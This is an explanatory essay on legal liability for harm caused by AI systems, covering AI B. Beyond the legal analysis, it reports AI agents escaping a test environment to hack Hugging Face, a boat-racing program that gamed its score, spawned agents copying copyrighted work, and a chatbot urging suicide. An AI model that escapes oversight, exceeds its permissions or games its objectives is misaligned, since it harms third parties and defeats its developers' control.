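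Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The wording about a separate entity is Rivers's reading of the argument, though press reports later attributed it to Air Canada.

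Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. An airline is normally vicariously liable for careless advice from its call-centre staff, and a chatbot is not a separate business like the bakery's courier firm.

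### A finding of carelessness

Moffatt had not named a legal basis for the claim, so Rivers treated it as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them untrue or misleading information, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. The reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to think that one part of an airline's website is less accurate than another, and shouldn't have to check one against the other.

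Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, so the case does not establish strict liability. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

Still, the finding of negligence rests on little evidence. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision contains nothing about how the airline had tested or monitored it. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness because two parts of the same website contradicted each other and the airline could not justify the contradiction. If a company offers no evidence of its precautions, liability for negligence can work much like strict liability.

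Air Canada also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, though it was best placed to prove it, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 when calculating damages. The damages came to $650.88, and with interest and tribunal fees Air Canada had to pay $812.02. Two small arithmetic errors in the decision appear to have cost Moffatt $20. Rivers refused to deduct a $200 coupon the airline had offered, because Moffatt said they had never accepted it.

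Air Canada also argued that the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, protected it. The airline did not supply the relevant terms, so Rivers held that it had not proved this defence. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company can avoid liability by telling customers in its terms not to rely on its chatbot.

The case is small for such a famous one. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* notes, and Business Law Today concedes that this is "not a court decision". A Canadian legal commentary, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental development of the law on older automated tools, which seems right. The ruling would not help the payroll clerk much. Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because they had relied on careless advice from a company they were dealing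 with, whereas the clerk only received the screening program's decision and did not rely on any information from it.

### The three clauses of California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 316 in October 2025. According to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), it added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is short enough to go through in full.

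Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is broad enough to include search engines and the programs that choose what people see on social media. The definition does not depend on opacity, so a lending model that a bank's staff can follow line by line also counts if it infers its outputs in this way. A chatbot that only recites a fixed script may not count, but its owner could hardly claim that it had acted on its own.

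Clause (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. If the payroll clerk sued in California, this would cover her employer, the software firm, the company that trained the underlying model and anyone who had adapted it. None of these defendants may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", and there is no exemption for small companies.

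AB 316 would only stop the clerk's employer from arguing that the program had rejected her by itself. It creates no new right to sue, so she would still need an existing claim, such as one for discrimination, and would have to prove every part of it.

Clause (c) preserves the other defences. A defendant may still present evidence that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else bears part of the blame (comparative fault). The software firm and the employer can therefore still blame each other. Neither could probably ask a jury to assign a percentage to the program, since clause (c) refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and clause (b) rules out blaming the AI.

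AB 316 falls well short of making companies fully responsible. A company can no longer argue that the system acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Claims that required proof of fault before 2026 still require it. The law also doesn't change the rules on whether a company pays all or part of the loss, or whether it can pass the cost on by contract.

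### A law that restates the law

Opponents of the original bill, which had no clause (c), thought it would do much more. TechNet, an industry group, objected that it would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk creating strict liability. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the bill settled what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when people could sue. It also predicted that a flood of lawsuits would discourage investment.

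The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis from that May, covers both objections, but the committee's staff found neither persuasive. They wrote that the bill merely codified the "obvious", a word they took from the Air Canada decision. They thought it left the basis for liability unchanged and removed only a theoretical defence that no one seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail if tried. They added that opponents had given no reason why a defendant should be able to escape liability by blaming its own tool.

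TechNet's worry had some basis, though. The same analysis quotes another committee's view that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and that the bill was meant to rule out this argument. If courts had read the bill that way, companies would have lost an important part of their defence to negligence claims.

By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their opposition. They said they understood the bill's purpose, and asked only that it not exclude evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that defendants could already present such evidence, and that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an autonomous AI. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, agreed that the bill would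 not make anyone's case easier to prove. The group called it "a small step" and wanted California to create a proper liability regime for AI.

The Senate then amended the bill, and the final text protects the kinds of evidence the opponents had listed. The opposition disappeared and the vote was unanimous, according to *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors. The institute wrote that the bill clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

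Nobody had won with this defence, but the institute supported banning it because technology companies can afford to litigate an unsettled question for years while an injured person waits. It also gave the example of Glimpse AI, which seemed ready to treat its product as a speaker in its own right. After a researcher complained that a chatbot had urged a user to die by suicide, the company declined to act, saying that moderating such conversations would censor its "AI's language and thoughts". The company wrote this in an email, not a legal defence, but it makes the ban look like a sensible precaution.

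The institute also compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot blame the dog for a bite. So even the sponsor's comparison involves a negligent owner.

### How a defendant can lose one defence and win with the other

Suppose a bakery in Sacramento installs an AI program to run its freezers on less electricity. After a few weeks the program begins switching the compressors on and off in a rhythm that no engineer chose. The vibration passes through a shared wall and cracks a plaster model that the sculptor next door spent a year making. She loses $40,000 and sues the bakery for negligence.

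Clause (b) bars the bakery's first reply, which is that it never told the program to do this and that the program found the rhythm by itself.

The bakery then argues that it could not have foreseen the damage. It bought the program from a reputable supplier, which had tested it for known dangers such as spoiled food and electrical faults. Several engineers testify that they had never heard of freezers breaking anything on the far side of a wall. Clause (c) allows this evidence. If the jury accepts it, no reasonable bakery would have guarded against this kind of harm, so the bakery was not negligent and owes the sculptor nothing. Under full responsibility, it would owe her the $40,000.

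Both replies start from the fact that the program did something nobody had planned. The first uses this fact to blame the program instead of the bakery. The second is that the bakery could not have been expected to foresee the damage, which would work just as well if an ordinary thermostat had jammed. The second reply is also easy to defeat, because the damage would have been foreseeable if the sculptor had complained a week earlier that her shelves were shaking and the bakery had ignored her.

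Much depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. The bakery will describe it as vibration damage through a wall, which sounds freakish. The sculptor's lawyer will say that programs often pursue their goals in ways nobody wanted, which is common knowledge. In a well-known case cited in the Assembly committee's analysis, a program playing a boat-racing game learned that it could score more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race.

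If it were enough to foresee that a program might do something strange, the unforeseeability defence would almost never succeed. Judges probably won't go that far, since negligence still requires a failure of care. But Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that juries may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

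### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to California's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. It alleges that the company deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

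The suit does not appear to rely on AB 316. The complaint's first page cites only California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community at large. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a later passage in which Bonta describes the legal basis in the same way, writing that the state's prohibitions on harming and deceiving the public are not new, though OpenAI's technology may be.

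AB 316 also could not have been the basis for a suit, because it only limits the defences a defendant may raise. It might matter later if OpenAI blames its agents' autonomy for the harm, but OpenAI could dispute that the law applies, since clause (b) concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of California, not Hugging Face.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint also seeks civil penalties. These remedies target OpenAI's conduct and would not settle who should pay for Hugging Face's losses.

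OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Since the break-in, Pusateri said, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The company says it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office.

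Pusateri did not claim that the agents alone were to blame. But the remark about other labs could be awkward for OpenAI if it later argues that it could not have foreseen the attack. The state would then want to know whether the labs identified the problem before July or only afterwards.

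## Treating software as an employee, and the question of whose knowledge counts

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its program, but a victim must still show that somebody at the company did something wrong, and often nobody did. One proposed solution is to treat the program as an employee, so that the company would pay for the program's errors as a bakery pays for its driver's mistakes.

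### Wrongs without a wrongdoer

Existing law can deal with a program's conduct when an employee planned it. Diamantis describes a US price-fixing case against companies that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. One company programmed its software to find the lowest price among sellers outside the conspiracy and go slightly below it. Another programmed its software to copy that price. The programs ran largely by themselves, but employees had designed them to collude. Prosecutors could therefore charge executives, and vicarious liability attributed the collusion to the companies.

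Suppose instead that two poster sellers each install a program that learns the most profitable prices, and both programs settle on the same high price. Customers lose as much money as before, but no employee has agreed to anything.

Claims for physical injury face a similar problem. In 2015 a robot at an American car plant entered an unauthorised area and crushed a worker, Wanda Holbrook, to death. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis explains that the husband had to find some earlier careless act that led to her death, because he couldn't simply allege that one of the companies had killed her.

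Diamantis thinks this gap gives companies a reason to automate too soon. If a bank is liable for a loan officer's misconduct but not for a program's, it may replace the officer even when the program is no better. Diamantis also argued in a post for Oxford Law Blogs that the bank may skimp on testing. The argument is plausible, but the incentive is weaker in areas such as anti-discrimination law, where a company can be liable without knowing that its program is biased.

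### Control and benefit

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis proposes that a company should be liable for a program's harm as if the program were a human employee, provided the company has substantial control over the program and benefits substantially from it. Control and benefit are the usual reasons for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

Diamantis considers either condition, control or benefit, too broad by itself. A data centre may be able to switch off any customer's program, but it would be odd to make the centre pay for what all those programs do. A restaurant gains customers when a map app sends people past its door, but it doesn't control the app's directions. In *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, Diamantis adds that liability would be unfair if the company never sought to benefit from the program, and unproductive if it lacked enough control to fix the program.

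The control requirement is hard to apply to opaque systems. A bank that cannot tell why its lending program makes mistakes might say that it cannot fix them and so lacks control. It would then escape liability because its program was incomprehensible, the opposite of what Martin's argument requires. The test works better if control means the power to retrain, restrict or withdraw a program, since a company can do these things without understanding how the program works.

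On that reading, a system built in-house is the easy case. A bank that writes its own lending program and uses it to approve loans both controls the program and benefits from it.

A rented system is harder. The payroll clerk's employer sets the cut-off score, decides whether a recruiter reads the rejected files and can cancel the licence, and it saves on recruiters' wages. The software firm controls the scoring method and earns the licence fee. Each has substantial control over part of the process, so a court could treat both as the program's employer, as courts sometimes do when one firm lends a worker to another. It would still need a separate rule for dividing the bill. (A court could also treat the vendor itself as the employer's agent, a theory that Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, applies to the hiring software company Workday.)

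Suppose the employer downloads a free model, adapts it to rank CVs and runs it on its own computers. The employer has nearly all the control and nearly all the benefit. The company that published the model may gain some publicity, but it earns no fee and cannot correct or recall the copies, so it would probably owe the clerk nothing. This could be harsh on a small employer, which is free to alter the model but may have nobody who knows how. It also excuses the company that made the model opaque, though Martin would hold that company at least partly responsible.

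### What the comparison with an employee brings with it

A bakery pays for its driver's crash only if the driver did something wrong. If courts treated a program exactly like an employee, they would need to decide when a program has been careless.

The obvious standard is that of a careful person doing the same job. The company would then answer, at most, for the wrongful rejections that a careful recruiter would have avoided. But programs and people make different mistakes. A program might wrongly reject 10 applicants where a careful recruiter would wrongly reject 20, yet reject one of the 10 because her CV was in an unusual font, which no careful recruiter would do. The company is at fault if a court judges each decision separately, but it did better than a careful person would have if the court judges the program's whole record. Full responsibility avoids this choice because it does not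 depend on anyone's carelessness, including the program's.

An employer can also escape liability when an employee acts outside the scope of the job, as the bakery's driver did when she borrowed the van on a Sunday. For the employer to be liable, American courts generally also require that the employee meant to benefit the company at least a little. A program has no time off and no intentions, so courts would need substitutes for both rules. OpenAI, for example, might say that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had left their assigned work. If courts accepted that, treating software as an employee would bring back the defense that AB 316 bans. Courts could avoid this by holding the company responsible when an agent pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means, just as an employer is responsible for a driver who disobeys orders on her round.

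In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis argues that any proposal of this kind should lead to good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption, and encourage good programming values such as explainability. Diamantis finds that most of the available models of vicarious liability fail.

The employee model would be fairly easy to adopt, because judges could extend a doctrine they already use without waiting for a legislature. It does less to encourage explainable software, since a company would owe the same for a given mistake whether its program was transparent or opaque. The company might prefer a transparent program because mistakes in it are easier to find and fix, but it might also prefer an opaque one because victims who cannot tell what went wrong seldom sue.

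### Laws that require a state of mind

Some laws apply only to people who act knowingly or on purpose, so treating a program's acts as the company's acts is not always enough. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis suggested that when a company uses a program to do an employee's job, a court should attribute to the company the same state of mind as it would if employees had behaved in the same way.

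Suppose a bank's trading program repeatedly buys shares in takeover targets just before the bank's own advisers announce the deals. If human traders had done this, a court might well infer that they knew about the takeovers. Diamantis's approach would let a court draw the same inference about the bank without anyone working out what happened inside the program.

However, the approach depends on a pattern, and a victim usually sees only one decision. The payroll clerk knows that the program rejected her, but not whom else it rejected. Treating software like an employee can also help the company avoid liability. American courts don't treat competitors as conspirators just because they charge the same price, so the two poster sellers whose programs learned to match each other's prices would probably be innocent, as would two shopkeepers who matched the prices in each other's windows.

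### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a case that depended on what a party knew, even though programs had made the trades. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making, continually offering to buy and sell so that other traders always had someone to deal with. Its program set these offers using prices from other exchanges.

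On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to that program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down until hardly any were left.

Two customers had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. On 19 April, using the few orders available, the exchange's software calculated that the customers might be unable to repay and automatically began buying ether on their behalf at the best price on offer.

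The best price on offer came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written nearly all of the program and had included a fallback price for times when there were too few orders. He had first set this at "a very high number", then at 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally at 10. The market rate was about 0.04.

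The two programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin per ether or slightly less. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, citing a term that made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. If a shop accidentally offers a printer worth thousands of dollars for $66, and a buyer realises the mistake and buys it anyway, a court can refuse to enforce the sale. In Singapore the contract is void if the buyer actually knew of a mistake about a basic term such as the price. If the buyer only ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside, but only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the customers were mistaken. But nobody at B2C2 knew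 about the trades until they were over.

### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges reasoned that a court had to look at what Boonen was thinking when he wrote the program to determine the knowledge behind its offers.

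Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't be expected to know about a future mistake "a la Nostradamus". The majority replied that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. It would be enough if Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and had set the price to take advantage of this. The court would also consider anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. A company could not discover a mistake, leave its program running to profit from it, and then plead that the programmer had been innocent.

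On the evidence, Boonen had not done this. He had included the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought a trade at that price was unlikely and never considered in detail how it might happen. The trial judge had called this opportunistic but not sinister.

The majority also doubted that the customers had made the right kind of mistake. The programs had calculated the price as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's exchange would keep working, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a deal, not its terms. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though the judges rejected a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

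Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen months earlier. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen's own reaction made the answer plain. At 6.15 the next morning he had emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". To the majority, the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades, and his alarm suggested he hadn't planned them.

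Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." People who trade by computer accept some risks, but he did not think these included being held to a deal that anyone would recognise at once as the result of a breakdown. Quoine's carelessness didn't change his mind, because a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because this would not have harmed any third party.

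The majority answers that the traders had agreed to deal through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. This is a fair point about professional traders, but it is much weaker for people such as the payroll clerk, who never agreed to let a program make the decision.

### When nobody chose the rule

The majority could question Boonen because he had typed in the fallback price and could say why. With a program that learns, there may be no such person. The trial judge saw this problem and said the law would have to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

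The word "deterministic" can mislead here, because many trained programs also give the same answer to the same input, at least when their developers switch off any randomness. The important difference is that nobody selected the rule that produces a trained program's answer, so the programmer may be as surprised by the result as anyone else.

A hypothetical home insurer lets a learning program set its renewal premiums and instructs it to maximise revenue. After two years, recently widowed customers are paying 30 percent more than similar customers, because they rarely shop around. Nobody gave the program information about marriages or deaths, though it could have picked up the pattern from changes in people's bills. Nobody at the insurer knows that widowed customers are paying more, and examining the program doesn't reveal why it set any particular premium. The law in this example punishes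 insurers that knowingly exploit vulnerable customers.

If a court applies the Quoine majority's approach, the insurer will probably win, because the programmer did not know that the program would single out widows. If the law also covered insurers that ought to have known, the programmer's position would be worse. A program that maximises revenue will tend to charge more to the customers least likely to leave, and a competent programmer should expect some of them to be vulnerable.

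The majority's attention to later knowledge would still be useful. If a complaints manager notices the pattern in March and the insurer leaves the program running until June, the insurer has known since March. Counting that knowledge gives companies some reason not to look for such patterns. Singapore's courts treat deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, but that rule doesn't cover an insurer that never suspected anything.

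Licensing software adds another complication. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's. If the insurer had licensed its program, the programmer would work for someone else. The majority referred to both the programmer and the person running the program, but did not have to decide whose knowledge counts when they belong to different companies and only one of them knows about a problem.

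Mance's approach works better for opaque systems, since a judge needs to know only the result and the circumstances. A reasonable insurance manager who was shown the premiums would have seen that widows were paying more. But Mance was deciding whether to undo a trade, and punishing a company for what a reasonable manager would have known is a bigger step. His approach also works best when the error is glaring, such as a price 250 times the market rate. A reasonable recruiter who saw the payroll clerk's score of 41 would not know whether anything had gone wrong.

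### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

The Australian law professor Elise Bant answers the question of whose knowledge counts differently. She argues that a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends, a view she calls systems intentionality. If a shop makes customers phone six times to get a refund, a court can conclude that the shop means to wear them down, even if no manager ever says so.

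The High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) gave this idea some support. The case concerned a college that offered online vocational courses. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) quotes two of the judges, who explain that the government paid eligible students' fees directly to the college under a loan scheme. The students owed the government the money. The college had used two checks to protect students from unsuitable or unwanted enrolments. It telephoned new recruits, and it withdrew inactive students before they became liable for the debt. In 2015 it dropped both checks, and many people ended up in debt for courses they never took.

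The case against the college centred on its removal of those two checks, according to *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* by the law firm Sparke Helmore. The High Court unanimously upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of Australian consumer law.

Bant called the ruling a landmark. She wrote in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024) that the High Court had found that companies think and act directly through their systems, policies and practices. This seems to overstate the ruling. Her note on the case for the University of Western Australia (2024) is more careful, and mentions two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, who cited her model in separate opinions. The case did not test the idea on a company in which nobody knew what was happening, because the college's managers had decided to remove the checks and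 the court also upheld the finding that its chief executive was knowingly involved.

A clear advantage of systems intentionality is that a court can examine the arrangements around opaque software without understanding the software itself. The insurer's instructions were to maximise revenue. If it also never checked who was paying more, and treated complaints about premiums as a chance to sell cheaper policies with less cover, a court could reasonably infer that it meant to charge people whatever they would put up with. Whether it meant to exploit widows is less clear, because that depends on how specific the intention has to be.

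But if the insurer had compared premiums across groups every month and missed the widows because it had no record of who was widowed, its system would show an intention to treat people fairly. The insurer would then have a good defence, even though the widows would have paid just as much. On this account, a company is responsible for what its arrangements reveal about its aims, and some harmful programs operate within well-meant arrangements.

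Bant later extended the idea to groups of companies in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), arguing that a system shared across a group will typically show the parent company's state of mind, which could help make the parent directly liable. That would make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by moving its software into a subsidiary. It is less clear whose intentions a program shows when an unrelated vendor designed it and the customer left the default settings unchanged.

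### Doing without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so laws that depend on intentions could let the companies that use these programs escape liability. They propose that courts judge the programs by objective standards, as they often judge people. For example, a driver who drifts across the road is negligent even if they believed they were driving well. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies that design and use the programs responsible, and think nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program instead of a person.

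If this were applied to the insurer, the dispute would no longer be about whether it acted "knowingly". A court would ask either whether the insurer had taken reasonable care to prevent its program from exploiting people, or whether the premiums themselves met an acceptable standard. An insurer that tested its program carefully could pass the first test and still fail the second. Judging only the insurer's care would be ordinary negligence, while judging the program's output would bring liability closer to being strict and make opacity matter much less.

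Removing intention also has a drawback, because intention often separates conduct people find acceptable from conduct they don't. Two petrol stations that charge the same price may be competing or conspiring, and an objective standard has to distinguish the two by some other means. A legislature might be reluctant to impose the penalties for deliberate fraud on a company that was merely careless.

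Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to keep the traditional questions and answer them with evidence about the program. They would have courts examine three of its characteristics after something has gone wrong:

- how far it pursues goals, in place of intent
- what it predicts, in place of foresight
- what safety measures it has, in place of reasonable care

A court would then draw a diagram of how people, companies and programs had influenced one another. It would use the diagram to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users, but would never hold the program itself liable.

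Their main example shows why they think this is necessary. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing illegal, didn't know about the copying, and could not easily have supervised it. The developer can reply that its agent has many lawful uses. Under the new approach, a court could look at whether the agent was built to collect material by any available means, whether it predicted that sites would object, and whether it had any safeguard against copying protected work.

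Some parts of the proposal are easier to apply to the insurer than others. A court can easily establish the program's goal, because the insurer wrote it down, and the lack of any safeguard for vulnerable customers. It is harder to establish what the program predicted. It may have estimated each customer's chance of leaving, or it may have set prices directly from customers' records. If nobody can tell which, the court has no evidence of foresight and has to rely mostly on the lack of safeguards. The case is then much like an ordinary claim that the insurer was careless.

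Mukherjee and Chang compare their approach with Roman law on slaves, who could trade but could not be sued as legal persons. A master owed the whole debt from a deal he had ordered, but if the slave was managing a fund the master had provided, the master owed no more than the fund was worth. A modern equivalent might make a company pay in full for what it told a program to do and cap what it owes for the rest. The cap would protect companies from ruinous claims, but if a program caused harm by doing something unexpected, the victim might have to bear any loss above it.

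The same writers go further in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). They propose that when nobody can separate what people contributed from what the program did, the law should stop trying to trace the cause and instead use strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or industries. Of these proposals, this comes closest to full responsibility. Under such a scheme, the insurer might have to compensate its widowed customers even if it had been careful and nobody had known about the pattern. A legislature would still have to decide what counts as harm, because everyone who pays a high premium loses money, but most have no claim.

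## Workday's hiring software: the company that sells the system and the company that uses it

In the United States, discrimination law already settles which losses count for job applicants. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a selection method that turns away older, Black or disabled applicants at a much higher rate than others, even if nobody intended it to. A claimant has to show that a specific hiring practice caused a significant disparity. If the payroll clerk were American, she could bring such a claim against the employer that rejected her, but it is less clear whether she could also sue the software firm. The federal court in San Francisco has been considering that question since 2023 in *Mobley v. Workday*, and Colorado has since passed a law covering both the companies that sell such software and the companies that use it.

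### One applicant and a hundred employers

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, and that all of them turned him down. Workday's software handles recruitment and other personnel work. One job matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12.55 in the morning and was rejected by 1.50.

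Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and, as Chang notes, named no employer. Suing the vendor made sense because any one employer might have rejected him for its own reasons, but Workday was the only company involved in the whole pattern of rejections.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley try again. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he thought was discriminatory.

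His second attempt got further. The federal statutes on discrimination by race, age and disability apply to an "employer", which they define to include "any agent of" an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between a person and a program doing that task.

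Lin gave the maker of a spreadsheet as an example of a vendor that is not an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, the employer alone decides whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Workday's website had advertised that it could speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates.

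Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that it seemed nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. The Quoine judges did not have to decide what happens when only one of two companies knows what a program is doing. Here, treating the vendor as an agent solves that problem by letting the victim sue the company that knew.

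Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it, though Mobley may ask to revive them if he finds evidence of intent. A judge at this stage has to assume that the complaint is true, so Lin decided only that Mobley could try to prove that Workday's software discriminates.

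### What the figure of 1.1 billion counts

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people with the same complaint can choose to join. This step was provisional, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Applicants would receive notice of the case, and Workday could later ask the judge to break up the group.

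To belong, a person must have been at least 40 and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and either the employer must have received that result or the system must have rejected the applicant automatically. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a refusal to recommend, but Lin left the parties to work out whether a "good" would. Chang reports that a further order in July 2025 brought in two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

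The figure of 1.1 billion applications comes from Workday's own brief. In the passage Lin quotes, Workday wrote that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday", so the figure is a count of rejections, although Chang writes that Workday had "processed" that many applications. It is not a count of people, since one person may have sent hundreds of applications, or of rejections by AI, since employers also use the platform to send rejections they decided on themselves.

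Workday cited the number to argue that the group would be too big to notify. Lin called it a rough estimate that didn't account for the limits on who could join, and added that a company can't avoid a notice because it allegedly discriminated against many people. More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### The rulings of 2026

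Workday next argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. It added that an earlier ruling in favour of applicants had relied on deference to a federal agency, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026. She dismissed the claims under California law because the plaintiffs had not tied them closely enough to the state. She also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, but gave the plaintiffs a chance to fix both sets of claims. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the order changed little.

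On 22 June Lin allowed the revised California claims to proceed, even for applicants who lived elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly designed and run its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. The disability claim survived too. The plaintiffs now alleged that the software could treat signs such as gaps in employment as evidence of illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The payroll clerk suspects that something similar happened with her two years out of work.

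In July the court refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The rulings on agency therefore still come from one trial judge, and none of them decides whether the software discriminates.

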